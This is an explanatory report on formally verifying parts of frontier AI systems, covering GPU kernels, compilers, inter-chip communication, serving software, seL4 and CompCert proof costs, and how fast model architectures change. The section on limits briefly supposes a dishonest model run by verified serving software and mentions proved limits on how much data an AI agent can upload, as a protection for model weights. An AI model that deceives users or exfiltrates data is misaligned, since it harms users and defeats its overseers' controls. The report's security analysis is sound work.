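# Architectural change and the timing of investment in verifying frontier AI components

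## What does it mean to verify part of a frontier AI system?

Formal verification means proving, with a machine checking every step, that a program or chip meets a precise statement of what it should do. Researchers have applied it to an operating-system kernel (seL4) and a compiler (CompCert), and more recently to the software that trains and runs large AI models. That software changes often, and proofs have been slow to write, so a finished proof may describe code that nobody runs any more. Whether that happens depends on which part of the system a team verifies and what it tries to prove about that part.

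### Specification, proof and checker

One of the smallest functions in a neural network is the rectifier, or ReLU, which returns positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A programmer might write it as "if x is less than 0, return 0; otherwise return x." To verify this program, one first needs a specification, which is a precise statement of what the program must be proved to do. The specification could be that for every 32-bit floating-point number x, the program returns the same value, including the sign of a zero, as the reference version in PyTorch, a widely used framework for defining models.

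A test compares the results for some values of x, while a proof covers every value, in this instance by cases. If x is above zero, the program correctly returns it unchanged. If x is below zero, the program correctly returns zero. If x is NaN ("not a number", the marker for an undefined result), the comparison with zero is false, so the program returns NaN, as the reference does. Floating-point arithmetic has two zeros, +0 and −0. The program handles +0 correctly, but −0 does not count as less than zero, so the program returns −0 where the reference returns +0. The proof fails because the program is wrong on this one input out of about 4.3 billion.

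*Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (Browne, Lee and Salvi, 2026) reports this fault in a GPU kernel, a function that thousands of threads run at once on a graphics processor. The language model Claude Opus 5 wrote the kernel and made the same mistake in three consecutive rounds. A test of a thousand random bit patterns would have had about a one in four million chance of including the one that triggers the fault. A tester could try every input to a ReLU on its own, but this kernel multiplied two matrices first, and there are too many pairs of matrices to try them all.

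A zero with the wrong sign will rarely cause harm, and the program is correct if the specification is written in terms of real numbers, which have only one zero. "Verified" therefore always means verified against a particular specification, which may be the wrong one. The system can also reject a correct program. Opus 5 next tried "if x is less than or equal to 0, return 0", which matched the reference on every input, but the system also rejected this version because its automation could not prove that it met the specification.

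People, and increasingly language models, write such proofs in proof assistants such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Isabelle. These programs check each step, so nobody has to trust the proof's author. Donaldson (2026) points out that a proof step invented by a language model can waste time but cannot make a sound checker accept a false theorem. A mistake in the specification can still go undetected, because the checker has nothing to compare the specification with.

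A proof's trusted base is everything it assumes without proof, including the specification, the checker and the description of the hardware. Browne and colleagues trust their own translator from GPU code into Lean. They also trust an automatic solver for logical and arithmetic formulas, and Lean does not re-check the solver's answers. Some assumptions are easier to overlook. *DafnyMPI* (2025) presents a library for verifying programs that exchange messages, and its proof that such programs never deadlock assumes an unlimited supply of message tags, although real tags can overflow.

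### The layers, and a property worth proving at each

A frontier AI system is a stack of components, and "verifying the system" could refer to any of them.

| Layer | What it does | A property worth proving |
|---|---|---|
| Model definition | Describes the network as mathematics | Two implementations of one model compute the same function |
| GPU kernels | Carry out operations such as matrix multiplication | Each matches its reference on every input, and no two threads conflict over memory |
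| Compiler | Turns the definition into a plan for many chips | The plan computes what the definition computes |
| Communication between chips | Combines partial results | Every chip ends up with the right total |
| Serving software | Runs the trained model for its users | One user's request cannot affect or expose another's |
| Operating system and network | Control what programs may read, write and send | No process can send out more than a set amount of data |
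| Chip | Executes instructions | Each instruction does what its formal description says |

At the top, *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) compares versions of the same model written for different frameworks. Most of the work further down uses the model definition as the specification. *TrainVerify* (Lu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the definition expresses what its developers want, and proves other things equal to it.

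Many errors can arise between a model's definition and the running model. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Amazon uses to test training runs. The system found 61 problems across three frameworks and five models. Of these, 32 were silent, meaning that training continued without an error while the loss kept falling. The system does not prove anything, but to build it the team had to write down what "correct" means for each part of a run. Some of those rules could serve as specifications almost unchanged, such as the rule that a resumed run must continue from the saved state, bit for bit. Others could not, such as the rule for a single training step, which allows an error of up to four times the measured noise. It is hard to see how anyone would prove a statement that depends on a measurement.

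Much of the recent effort has gone into GPU kernels. In *LARK*, Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026) use language models to write Lean proofs that a GPU kernel computes the same result as its PyTorch reference. The proofs rest on a machine model, a formal description of what each hardware instruction or language operation does, which the team fixed in advance and compared with real chips on random inputs. Their running example is a matrix multiplication of about 300 lines in PTX, Nvidia's low-level instruction language, that copies slabs of data into memory shared by 32 threads. If the programmer leaves out one barrier, an instruction that makes threads wait for each other, a thread may overwrite a slab that another is still reading, which is a data race. The faulty version can still pass every test, because on a given chip the reads may always finish in time, even though PTX does not guarantee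 that order. The attempted proof fails, and the failure identifies two threads accessing the same memory cell.

LARK would not catch the negative zero, though, because it reasons over exact real numbers and leaves rounding to tests. Browne and colleagues do catch it, but their Lean proof assumes there are no data races, which a separate tool has to establish. Two teams can therefore both report a verified GPU kernel but have proved rather different things.

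Two projects verify the compiler layer by translation validation, which means they check each output of the compiler against its input instead of proving the compiler correct once for all inputs. *Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks* (2025) compares the graph of operations before optimization with the graph after it, applying rewriting rules until the two either merge or leave mismatched nodes. Lu and colleagues try to prove that g(x) = f(x) for every input x, where f is the model definition and g is the plan that spreads it over many chips. For example, if two chips each hold part of a gradient, r₂ and r₃, the proof must show that the corresponding piece of the original gradient equals r₂ + r₃ and that both chips end up holding that whole piece. If a developer forgets the step that adds the parts, each chip is left with only its own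 part and the proof fails. The team checked plans for Llama 3 with 405 billion parameters and DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion, and the largest took up to 47 hours.

Another compiler then turns the GPU kernel into machine code. Donaldson recalls that when he lectured on proving GPU kernels free of data races, people often asked whether he could trust that compiler. He and a student then tested compilers for OpenCL, a language for GPU kernels, on random programs and found more than 50 bugs.

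Communication between chips has unusually clear specifications. In an all-reduce, every process contributes an array and receives the combined result, so a correct all-reduce must give the same result as a reduction followed by a broadcast. MPICH, a widely used communication library, contains seven main algorithms for all-reduce. Hovland (2025), in *VSS Challenge Problem*, examined three of them and verified two, after small changes to the code that the verification tool required. For one of the two, known as recursive doubling, the result holds for up to ten array elements and ten processes when the operation is a sum or product, and up to five of each for a minimum or maximum. The tool could not model the kind of message the third algorithm uses. *EPIC* (2026) reports an exhaustive search through the states of a new communication design, which stayed correct when the network lost, reordered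 or duplicated packets. That search covered a small network and checked the design, not the code that implements it. Both results are stronger than a test, but neither is a proof for every size, so they don't extend to a training cluster with thousands of chips.

Donaldson sees serving software as a verification target that is unusually well defined for a large system, because a language model computes its next token as a mathematical function of its weights and the text so far. Fast servers use caching and batch many users' requests together, and a proof would have to show that neither changes the function. He also wants proofs that users who share a chip are isolated, so that they cannot interfere with one another.

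Further down, the properties concern security. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked experts from industry, government and civil society to rank areas of work, and formal verification of security properties ranked ninth in importance. The paper's examples include isolation between processes, control over what each process may read or write, and a proved upper limit on how much data a machine or an AI agent can upload to outside networks. The upload limit would matter for protecting model weights because they are stored in very large files.

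The lowest layer is the chip, where Zhang and colleagues have to assume that the hardware's matrix instruction does what their machine model specifies. Before signing off a design, chip designers rely on commercial tools to check that two descriptions of a circuit agree. Donaldson and his collaborators tested such tools with random designs and found cases where they would certify something false.

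These proofs depend on one another. A proof about a training plan assumes that the GPU kernels and the communication library are correct, and a proof about a GPU kernel assumes that the chip is correct. Replacing a chip or library can therefore undermine a proof that depends on it, even if the code that the proof covers hasn't changed.

None of the properties in the table concerns what a trained network has learned. Proving that a model won't deceive its users or help with a cyberattack would require a precise statement of good behaviour, which no one has. Gekker and colleagues similarly distinguish the security of the system around a model from the behaviour of the model itself. Even perfectly verified serving software would run a dishonest model correctly, though it could still limit what the model can access.

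### Architectural churn and the objection of 1979

Architectural churn is the frequent replacement of model architectures, GPU kernels and training or serving software. Wen and colleagues describe a training job as combining code that different teams change on their own schedules, while new models keep bringing new types of layer for each framework to support. Lu and colleagues give churn as one reason for not trying to verify the whole training stack, which includes the framework, compiler, GPU kernels, communication library and scheduler. They argue that new optimizations and new ways of splitting up the work appear so quickly that a verified stack would be hard to maintain. They also cite the number of components and hardware vendors' closed code as obstacles.

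The objection is much older than these systems. Its classic statement is in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979), though most of that paper makes a different argument. It argues that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues read its proof, retell it and use it, and that nobody will ever do that with 20,000 lines of program verification. The paper is combative, and Lipton (2019) reports in *A Polemical Overreach?* that the editor of a collection of classic computer-science papers passed on a colleague's complaint about its tone.

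The paper's argument about change does not depend on its argument about readers. According to the paper, a sufficiently fanatical researcher might spend two or three years verifying a significant piece of software if assured that it would remain stable, but people have to maintain and modify real programs. The paper argues that there is no reason to believe verifying the modified program will be any easier than verifying the first, or that a proof will transfer to another program, "not even to a program only one single line different from the original". Its reasoning is that altering one line, sometimes one bit, can wreck a program unpredictably, so a small code change may require more than a small edit to the proof.

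The argument has three premises, and it needs all of them.

1. Proofs are slow. Two or three years was a guess, and a guess about people working by hand. In 1979, by the paper's own account, nobody had yet verified a working system.

2. Code changes fast. De Millo and colleagues say the same of specifications: those of algorithms hold for decades or even centuries, while those of real systems "vary daily or hourly". AI systems straddle that division. Matrix multiplication means what it meant in 1979, however often engineers rewrite the GPU kernel that performs it. What a training framework has to support is much less settled.

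3. Little of a proof carries over. This premise has the thinnest support in the paper, whose authors say only that they see no reason to believe otherwise. It also covers their doubt that the verification of a large system can be the sum of many small ones. If it can be, a change to one component may leave the proofs of the others standing.

If any of these premises fails for a component, the conclusion no longer follows for that component. Weekly changes need not be a problem for a team that can produce a proof in an afternoon, and a slow proof may be well worth producing for code that stays unchanged for ten years. Donaldson, who quotes the 1979 passage, puts most weight on the third premise. He points to growing evidence that language models are good at proof repair, which means adapting an existing proof to changed code. If they can update proofs largely automatically as code changes,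 he thinks the old argument "would then lose much of its force".

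## What did verified operating systems and compilers cost, and what did each change add?

Most of what is known about the effort needed to keep a proof up to date comes from seL4, an operating-system kernel that a research group in Sydney first verified in 2009. A kernel controls memory, the processor and access rights for every other program. seL4 is a microkernel, which means it does only this and leaves the rest, such as file systems, to programs running on top of it. People wrote its proofs in Isabelle without help from language models, so the figures below measure human labour.

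### The first proof of seL4

In 2009 seL4 consisted of 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly. The proof covered 7,500 of the C lines and left out the assembly and the code that starts the machine, according to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*, a page kept by the group behind seL4. The proof is usually described as 200,000 lines long, but that total includes proofs generated by a program. People wrote about 165,000 lines, according to *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), a post on operating-systems researcher Gernot Heiser's blog, microkerneldude.

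The proof connects three descriptions of seL4. An abstract specification states what each system call does, an executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms, and the C code is what runs. The team proved that the C code does only what the executable specification allows, which in turn does only what the abstract specification allows. Linking the two specifications took 8 person-years, while linking the C code to the executable specification took less than 3. About 80% of those 8 person-years went into invariants, which are statements that must hold before and after every system call. For example, every reference that seL4 might use must point to an object of the expected type. The team proved more than 150 invariants, and most of them depended on others, which made some later changes very laborious.

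Published totals for the effort differ because they count different things.

| Person-years | What the figure includes |
|---|---|
| 2.2 | Designing, writing and testing the code, including a prototype in Haskell |
| 11 | The proofs specific to seL4 |
| 20 | Those proofs, plus 9 person-years on tools and proof libraries that other projects can reuse |
| 25 | Everything, including the code, exploratory work and models that the team later dropped |
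| 6 | The team's estimate for proving a similar microkernel with the tools it now had |

In *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems*, Klein gives the total as 25 person-years, with about 12 spent verifying seL4 itself. Toby Murray (2015), a member of the team, told readers of the seL4 mailing list to rely on a 2014 count instead. That count gives 20.5 person-years for the proof and 2.2 for the code, so the proof took about nine times as much work as the code, or about five times excluding the reusable tools.

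Comparisons with ordinary software vary as well. *Provably Trustworthy Systems* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2017) puts the cost at about five times that of good conventional engineering. *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff*, a 2016 post by microkerneldude, puts it at two to three times the cost of Pistachio, an unverified microkernel from a similar university setting, but leaves out the tools. Dollar figures are the least dependable. Klein gives $700 per line for 25 person-years and the 2014 count gives $362 per line for 22.7, so the two must have used very different costs per person-year.

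Testing and student projects had found 16 defects in the C code before its verification began in earnest, and the verification found another 144.

### What later changes cost

Re-verification is the work of restoring a proof after the code changes. The seL4 team said it could not give a general formula for how much work this takes, but it recorded several cases.

| Change to seL4 | Size of the change | Work on the proof, for one person |
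|---|---|---|
| A small local optimization | About a day's work | 2–3 days |
| A system call that combines several existing ones | A day's work | Less than a week |
| A faster path for common messages | A substantial optimization | About 5 months |
| A redesign of scheduling | Small edits to almost every part that uses the scheduler | 9 months |
| Single-use "reply capabilities" | Less than 5% of the code | About a year |
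| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | 12% of the prototype changed and another 37% added | 1.5–2 years |

The addition of reply capabilities to seL4 shows why the number of changed lines is a poor guide to proof effort. A program on seL4 can use an object only if it holds a capability, which is a pointer with access rights attached. A reply capability lets a program answer one message and is then deleted. Creating or deleting a capability is safe only under many conditions, and seL4 had previously done both only where those conditions held. Now both happened during message passing. The seL4 team had to prove the conditions again for many new code paths, found that some of them were false, and had to change invariants and re-prove them for the whole system.

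The team described the one person-year spent on reply capabilities as 17% of the original proof effort, and the work on interrupts and page tables as 32% of the effort up to that point. One person-year is 17% of about six, so the first percentage must be relative to the unfinished proof. The finished proof took 11 person-years, and the work on reply capabilities equaled about 9% of that.

These cases partly support the 1979 objection. A small edit can do disproportionate damage, but re-verifying seL4 was much easier than verifying it the first time. Even the most laborious change on record took about a third as much effort as the work already done, and the team found that re-verifying local optimizations always took little effort, roughly in proportion to the size of the change. The proof also removed one common reason for changing code, since verified code needs no fixes for implementation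 bugs.

### Growth, new processors and who pays

The recorded cases are a biased sample, because the people who maintained the proof also helped choose which changes to make. Gerwin Klein (2015) wrote on the seL4 mailing list that the team tried to pick changes compatible with the way seL4 works. Experimental features went onto a separate, unverified branch, where some had been waiting for a while. Klein called predicting the cost of a new proof "a bit of a black art". Anyone who wanted a verified feature or a port to a new processor that the team had not already planned had to provide enough money to make it worthwhile.

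In at least one place, the verified code was slower than the team's best unverified code. Sending a message is the operation that matters most for a microkernel's speed, and by 2014 it took 227 processor cycles in the verified version and 188 in the unverified one. The team saw no fundamental obstacle to verifying the faster version. But the best code for this operation depended on the processor generation and kept changing, and each optimization usually gained little, so the team did not think it worth re-verifying every time. People who write GPU kernels face the same situation, except that each cycle is worth more money.

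The seL4 proofs grew from 200,000 lines in 2009 to about 500,000 in 2015 and over 600,000 in 2017. *Proof Robustness in the seL4 verification* (Klein and Kolanski, 2021) gives a figure of one million. Much of this growth comes from new theorems, so it does not measure upkeep. For example, a proof that seL4 keeps one program's data confidential from another took about 41 person-months, but nearly half of that time went into making the abstract specification deterministic and updating the existing proofs to match.

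Another part of the growth comes from new hardware. In *A Million Lines of Proof About a Moving Target*, Andronick (2019) notes that "the seL4 proof" is really a number of proofs about versions with different processors and features. The 2009 proof covered one processor architecture. By 2021 there were proofs for three, which Andronick (2022) lists in *The seL4 Verification Journey* as 32-bit Arm, 64-bit x86 and 64-bit RISC-V, and work on 64-bit Arm was just starting. None of these accounts gives the person-years that a port took. This gap matters because a port is the closest parallel to moving a verified GPU kernel to a new chip.

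According to seL4 maintainers Klein and Kolanski, a change requires little or no proof work if an abstraction hides it from the proof. For instance, many optimizations of the C code don't affect the security proofs, because those proofs refer only to the abstract specification. The RISC-V proof went much faster because the team could describe that processor's regular page tables once, with parameters. A change that breaks an abstraction can require a great deal of proof work, and Klein and Kolanski name support for several processor cores as a feature that is hard to hide behind an abstraction. Updates to Isabelle can also break proofs, even when seL4's code stays the same.

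By then the maintainers had moved from a research project to a business, Proofcraft, and they called the upkeep "commercially viable". They had an interest in saying so because they were "betting the company on it", but they also had more to lose than an academic group if they were wrong.

### Why the size of the statement matters

seL4 has about 20 lines of proof per line of code, while several later systems have between 5 and 10. The lower ratios may not reflect progress, because the length of a proof also depends on how much the specification requires. microkerneldude calls the ratio meaningless and uses a sorting function to explain why. If the specification requires only that the output be a sorted list of the same length as the input, a function that ignores its input and returns 0, 1, 2 and so on would meet it. A better specification also requires every number in the output to come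 from the input, and a complete one requires each number to occur equally often in both. The same sorting code can meet all three specifications, but the proof gets longer each time.

Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015), in *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification*, studied 15,018 lemmas from seL4 and two other large projects, with about 215,000 lines of proof between them. They found that the length of a proof grows with the square of the size of its statement, measured by the number of distinct definitions the statement involves. A statement with twice as many definitions therefore needs about four times as much proof. A separate comparison within seL4 found that effort grows in proportion to proof length. Together, the two results suggest that effort grows with the square of the specification's size.

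The evidence for this is decent but not strong enough to estimate a project's cost. Klein and colleagues explain that the pattern is usually much weaker unless one first excludes definitions that a lemma mentions but its proof never uses. The multiplier also differs widely between projects. A wider study of about 200 entries in an archive of Isabelle proofs found a good fit in only about 50, although proofs about software were the most prominent among those 50.

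If proof length does grow with the square of specification size, a specification that grows by 10% needs a proof about 21% longer, and each new feature adds more proof than the last one of the same size. Dividing a system into ten equal parts would cut the total proof to about a tenth, because each part would need only a hundredth of the original proof. A real system would save less, because someone must also specify the interfaces and prove that the parts work together. Heiser doubts that seL4 could have saved anything this way, because almost everything in it is connected to everything else. A GPU kernel that multiplies two matrices has far fewer connections to the code around it.

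### A verified compiler and a verified authorization engine

CompCert is a compiler for the programming language C with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the source program does. Donaldson gives its size as 42,000 lines of Coq. About 6,000 of these are the compiler, and about 4,000 define what programs mean in C, the intermediate languages and machine language. The other 32,000 are the proof. Supporting a new processor would require defining its machine language and proving that the translation into it is correct. The proofs for the earlier stages of the compiler should still hold, because they do not depend on the processor.

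Klein and colleagues also describe CompCert as a commercial product. But these figures cover a single point in time, and they don't include the person-years spent building the compiler or the work added by later processors and changes to C. CompCert is therefore good evidence that a verified compiler can be useful to industry, but much weaker evidence than seL4 of how much work upkeep takes.

Change is better documented for the authorization engine of Amazon Web Services (AWS), which decides whether to allow a customer's request. Other services call it more than a billion times a second. After about a decade of use, its maintainers found it increasingly hard to be sure that a complex change would not break something for an existing customer. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*, by Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues, describes the four years they spent building a verified replacement,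 which went live in 2024. They verified the engine so that they could change it more quickly and safely. The 1979 argument includes only the work that change creates for the prover, and leaves out that a proof can make change less risky.

The team first considered verifying the existing Java code, but the available tools didn't work well with features such as exceptions and mutable state. So they wrote a new engine in Dafny, a language that keeps code and proofs together and uses an automatic solver for most of the proving. The implementation has 2,751 lines, and the specification and proofs have another 11,570. Writing the implementation, specification and proofs took only a third of the effort. The rest was split equally between testing and building a compiler that turns the Dafny code into readable Java. The team needed the tests to check that the specification matched what the old engine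 did. When they ran both engines on live traffic, they found seven mismatches, all due to errors or gaps in the specification. The final version gave the same results as the old engine on 10¹⁵ requests and was about three times as fast.

Automated proofs are more likely than hand-written ones to break after an unrelated edit, because the solver searches for them by rules of thumb and may not find them again. As the project grew, most changes to the code or its environment broke at least one proof, and the repairs delayed deployments by up to 14 days.

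Chakarov and colleagues dealt with this by running all verification in one standard environment, measuring each proof's fragility and blocking changes that made it much worse, and rewriting the most fragile proofs to leave less for the solver to work out. Proofs in the text-processing module grew from 300 lines to 1,100, while the number of fragile proof steps across the project fell from 41 to 4. The developers of Cedar, another Amazon authorization system, had similar trouble and tried moving their proofs from Dafny to Lean, reasoning that more detailed proofs need less maintenance.

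A team that relies on a solver may therefore save work on the first proof but lose some of that saving to later upkeep. For software that changes every week, the upkeep matters more. The engine's builders report that they can now make changes quickly and that none of their optimizations altered a decision. But they give no cost per change, so their experience can't be compared with the seL4 figures.

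Amazon took the same approach with its Nitro Isolation Engine, which keeps customers' virtual machines apart on servers with its Graviton5 chips. Engineers designed the component for verification from the start. Amazon's announcement reports about 260,000 lines of Isabelle models and proofs, and a later talk puts the total at about 330,000.

### Efforts that fell short

Successful projects are more likely to publish their costs, but some failures are on record. In the 1970s a team at UCLA tried to verify a secure version of Unix. After five person-years it had finished 90% of the specification and 20% of the proofs, and the simplifications it had made for the proof slowed the system down by a factor of ten. The Provably Secure Operating System project, from the same period, never completed any substantial proofs about its code. Later, the VFiasco and Robin projects tried to verify operating-system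 kernels written in C++. They produced a precise model of a large part of the language but verified little of the code.

Commercial teams have sometimes settled for less than a full proof. In *Combining Mechanized Proofs and Model-Based Testing in the Formal Analysis*, Becker, Crespo and colleagues combined proofs with systematic testing of NOVA, a small hypervisor (a program that runs several operating systems on one machine). The company they worked for had invested in verifying NOVA, and they point to the difficulty of applying formal methods to such low-level code. In 2021, researchers working on KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, judged that verifying the whole system, the usual approach, was largely out of reach for a full-featured commercial hypervisor. They reduced the amount of proof needed by modifying KVM so that a small core protects the data of its virtual machines. By verifying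 that core, they proved that the modified system, SeKVM, keeps the data safe.

In the cases with a stated reason, the difficulty was the proof itself rather than the pace of change. The UCLA team, for example, had only rudimentary tools and serious trouble even with pointers. These cases are weak evidence that rapid change won't hinder the verification of AI software, because a team that knows its target will change every month may never start, leaving no failed project to count.

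### Which AI components resemble the survivors

The verified systems that lasted are small. seL4 has about 10,000 lines of C, CompCert has about 6,000 lines of Coq besides its proof, and Amazon's authorization engine has fewer than 3,000 lines of Dafny. Many GPU kernels are smaller still, such as the matrix multiplication of about 300 lines that Zhang and colleagues verified. The algorithms that combine results across chips are also small, but training frameworks, compilers for AI models and complete serving systems are large. Even a short program can be hard to verify, especially when it runs in parallel. A GPU kernel runs thousands of threads, whereas the 2009 proof covered seL4 on a single processor core, and seL4's maintainers still counted multiple cores among the difficult features in 2021.

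The verified systems that have lasted also have interfaces that change much more slowly than the code behind them. The authorization engine takes a list of policies and a request and returns a decision, however its engineers rewrite the code inside. Matrix multiplication and all-reduce have similarly stable interfaces, and the rule that one user's request must not expose another's is also stable, but a training framework's interface is not. The hardware must also change slowly enough for engineers to keep the machine model up to date. seL4 took twelve years to go from one verified processor architecture to three, and no AI company would wait that long to use a new chip.

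The layers that have least to do with AI are the most likely to have long service lives. Operating systems, hypervisors and access control can stay in use for a decade or more, and the companies that train frontier models depend on them. The seL4 and Amazon figures apply almost directly to these layers, but less well to GPU kernels, which engineers rewrite far more often.

The seL4 team could also leave a faster version unverified, or keep a new feature on a separate branch until someone had time to prove it correct, an advantage that counts of lines or years don't measure. A team verifying GPU kernels at an AI company will rarely have that choice. If the unverified version is faster, the company will probably run it unless re-verification is quick enough that nobody has to wait.

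## How fast do model architectures, GPU kernels and training software change?

Some parts of a large language model have hardly changed since 2017, while others last less than a year. In *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, Raschka compares GPT-2 (2019) with DeepSeek V3 (2024) and Llama 4 (2025) and notes "how structurally similar these models still are". Yet between 2022 and 2026, programmers published four successive versions of the leading GPU kernel for attention, the central operation in all three models. How often a proof needs updating therefore depends on which part it covers and on whether a change affects what the code computes or only how fast it runs.

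### Changes of function and changes of implementation

A change of function alters what a component computes, so it needs a new specification and a new proof. A change of implementation alters only how the code computes the same result, usually to save time or memory, so the old specification still applies and only the proof needs work.

Attention can undergo either kind of change. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and attention lets it use earlier tokens when it processes the current one. The model computes a query vector q for the current token, and a key vector kᵢ and a value vector vᵢ for each token it may look at. The output is a weighted average of the values:

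output = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …, where wᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ/√d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/√d)

Here d is the length of the vectors, and softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. FlashAttention, a family of GPU kernels, changes the implementation but not the function. It evaluates exactly this formula in tiles small enough to stay in the chip's fast memory. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) puts its speed at two to three times that of standard PyTorch attention. Many models of 2026 instead change the function by letting each query use only 2,048 selected tokens, so the sums run over fewer terms and give a different answer.

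Because of rounding, floating-point addition gives slightly different results in different orders. A GPU kernel that adds the same numbers in a new order can therefore meet a specification over real numbers but violate one that requires identical bits. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, requires identical bits. According to its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a token's result must not depend on its position in a batch, and training must be repeatable. To achieve this, the company mostly stopped using a common method of splitting one matrix product across processors, and it replaced Nvidia's matrix library with its own.

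The newest FlashAttention raises a similar problem. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), it avoids the chip's slow exponential instruction by using a polynomial approximation. The intended function is still softmax, so a proof over real numbers that treats the exponential as exact would be unaffected, but a proof that bounds the rounding error would have to be redone for the polynomial.

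### The parts of a transformer and their replacements

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that each apply attention and then a feed-forward network. The feed-forward network processes each token separately, and the nonlinear function inside it is called its activation. A mixture of experts splits the feed-forward network into many smaller ones and sends each token to a few of them. Position encoding marks the order of the tokens. Normalization rescales vectors to keep the numbers in a safe range. A residual connection adds each part's output to its input. Two other choices mainly affect training and speed. The optimizer is the rule for updating the model's weights, and the number format sets how many bits each number gets.

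Two collections of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, show which designs are in use. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) lists 59 releases from 14 model families between 2022 and September 2026. *Attention Mechanism Distribution* (Raschka) counts the attention designs of 138 models, some of which combine several designs. The table below gives the approximate years in which each design became common. Only the years for attention designs are based on a systematic list.

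| Component | Design | Introduced | Common from | In current models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Multi-head | 2017 | 2017 | Rarely (4 of 138) |
| | Grouped-query | 2023 | 2024 | Yes (96 of 138, with close relatives) |
| | Latent | 2024 | 2025 | Yes (36 of 138) |
| | Sparse, with learned selection | 2025 | 2026 | Yes, and spreading |
| | Linear layers mixed with ordinary ones | 2020 | 2026 | Yes (23 of 138) |
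| Position encoding | Learned absolute | 2017 | 2018 | Rarely |
| | Rotary | 2021 | 2023 | Yes, often in only some layers |
| Normalization | LayerNorm | 2016 | 2017 | Rarely |
| | RMSNorm | 2019 | 2023 | Yes |
| Activation | GELU | 2016 | 2018 | In a few, such as Gemma 4 |
| | SwiGLU | 2020 | 2023 | Yes |
| Feed-forward network | Mixture of experts | 2017 | 2025 | Yes, in most large models |
| Residual connection | Single stream | 2015 | 2017 | Yes |
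| | Several streams | 2024 | Not yet | In several models of 2026 |
| Optimizer | AdamW | 2017 | 2020 | Yes, often for only some weights |
| | Muon | 2024 | 2026 | Yes, in several leading models |
| Number format | BF16 (16 bits) | 2018 | 2021 | Yes |
| | FP8 (8 bits) | 2022 | 2025 | Yes |
| | FP4 (4 bits) | 2023 | Not yet | For some weights and operations |

Attention has changed most, mainly to reduce memory use. A model must store the keys and values of every earlier token, and multi-head attention stores a separate set for each of its many parallel heads. Grouped-query attention lets several heads share one set. Latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, stores a compressed version. Sparse attention reads only selected tokens, and linear attention summarizes all earlier tokens in a fixed-size state, from which the model can no longer retrieve individual tokens.

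DeepSeek-V4 compresses each group of tokens into a single entry. Some layers then select a few of these entries for each query, while others compress much more heavily and read all the entries. DeepSeek calculates that, at a context of one million tokens, the stored keys and values take up about 2% of the memory that a common grouped-query design would need. Developers are unlikely to give up a saving that large to keep a proof valid.

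Developers increasingly combine such designs in one model. Tan and colleagues found that none of the 6 models they examined from 2022 and 2023 were hybrids, compared with 9 of the 25 from 2024 and 2025 and 17 of the 27 from 2026. They describe this as diversification rather than convergence on one design. All eleven leading open-weight models they compared in September 2026 still retrieved individual tokens in at least some layers, so linear attention has reduced the number of ordinary attention layers but not eliminated them.

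The other parts of the layer have changed less. RMSNorm and SwiGLU have been the usual choices since about 2023, although developers keep adding normalization in new places, such as on the queries and keys. Rotary position encoding is still common but no longer universal. Meta's Muse Spark Open, for example, uses it only in layers that attend only to nearby tokens, according to Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a set of fact sheets on open-weight models.

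The mixture-of-experts design has lasted, but its details keep changing. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) describes five parts of the design that have evolved in parallel, including the size of the experts, the rule that assigns tokens to them and the way chips exchange tokens. Some changes would take a programmer only a minute to make but still alter the specification. For example, DeepSeek-V4 keeps its predecessor's mixture-of-experts framework but scores experts using the square root of the softplus function, where DeepSeek-V3 used the sigmoid function.

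### The residual connection starts to move

For years the residual connection looked like the fixed point of the architecture. If x is the input to a part of the model and F(x) is what that part computes, the output is x + F(x). DeepSeek-V4 replaces this with several parallel streams, stored as the rows of a matrix X:

new X = BX + C·F(AX)

The matrix A combines the streams into one input for F, C distributes the result back over the streams, and B mixes the streams. DeepSeek found that training with many layers often became unstable when B was unconstrained. It therefore makes the entries of B non-negative and rescales its rows and columns over 20 rounds so that each sums to one, which prevents mixing from amplifying the signal. With only one stream, B would have to equal 1, and the rule would be close to the old rule.

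Raschka's fact sheets show variants of this design in GLM-5.3-Flash, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and in Tencent's Hy4. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next change the residual path in other ways. GLM-5.4, from November 2026, runs 28 of its 78 layers twice. All of these models still add updates to a running state, and most models still use a single stream. But if a team had chosen to verify the exact residual formula in 2024 because it seemed the safest target, its specification would not cover several of today's leading models.

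### Optimizers and number formats

AdamW was the standard optimizer for years, and it adjusts each weight separately. Muon treats a matrix of weights as a whole. In DeepSeek-V4 it takes a running average of the gradients, M, and applies the following step ten times, with fixed coefficients a, b and c that change after the eighth:

M ← aM + b(MMᵀ)M + c(MMᵀ)²M

This brings the matrix's singular values close to 1, so that a few strong directions do not dominate the update. DeepSeek kept AdamW for some parts, such as the embeddings that turn tokens into vectors. A few months later, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reported better results from splitting the query weights by head before applying Muon, and noted that the GLM-5 and Kimi K3 teams had confirmed the advantage. The same report introduced another update rule for a new type of memory table. Optimizers are changing quickly after a long stable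 period, but only training software runs them, so a proof about serving software does not need to cover them.

Developers have more often added new number formats than replaced old ones. DeepSeek-V4 stores most expert weights in FP4 and most of its cached keys and values in FP8, with BF16 for the part that carries position. Chips send the experts' gradients to each other in BF16 and add them in 32-bit precision. A proof about rounding in this model would have to cover all four formats and the conversions between them.

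### How long does a developer keep one attention design?
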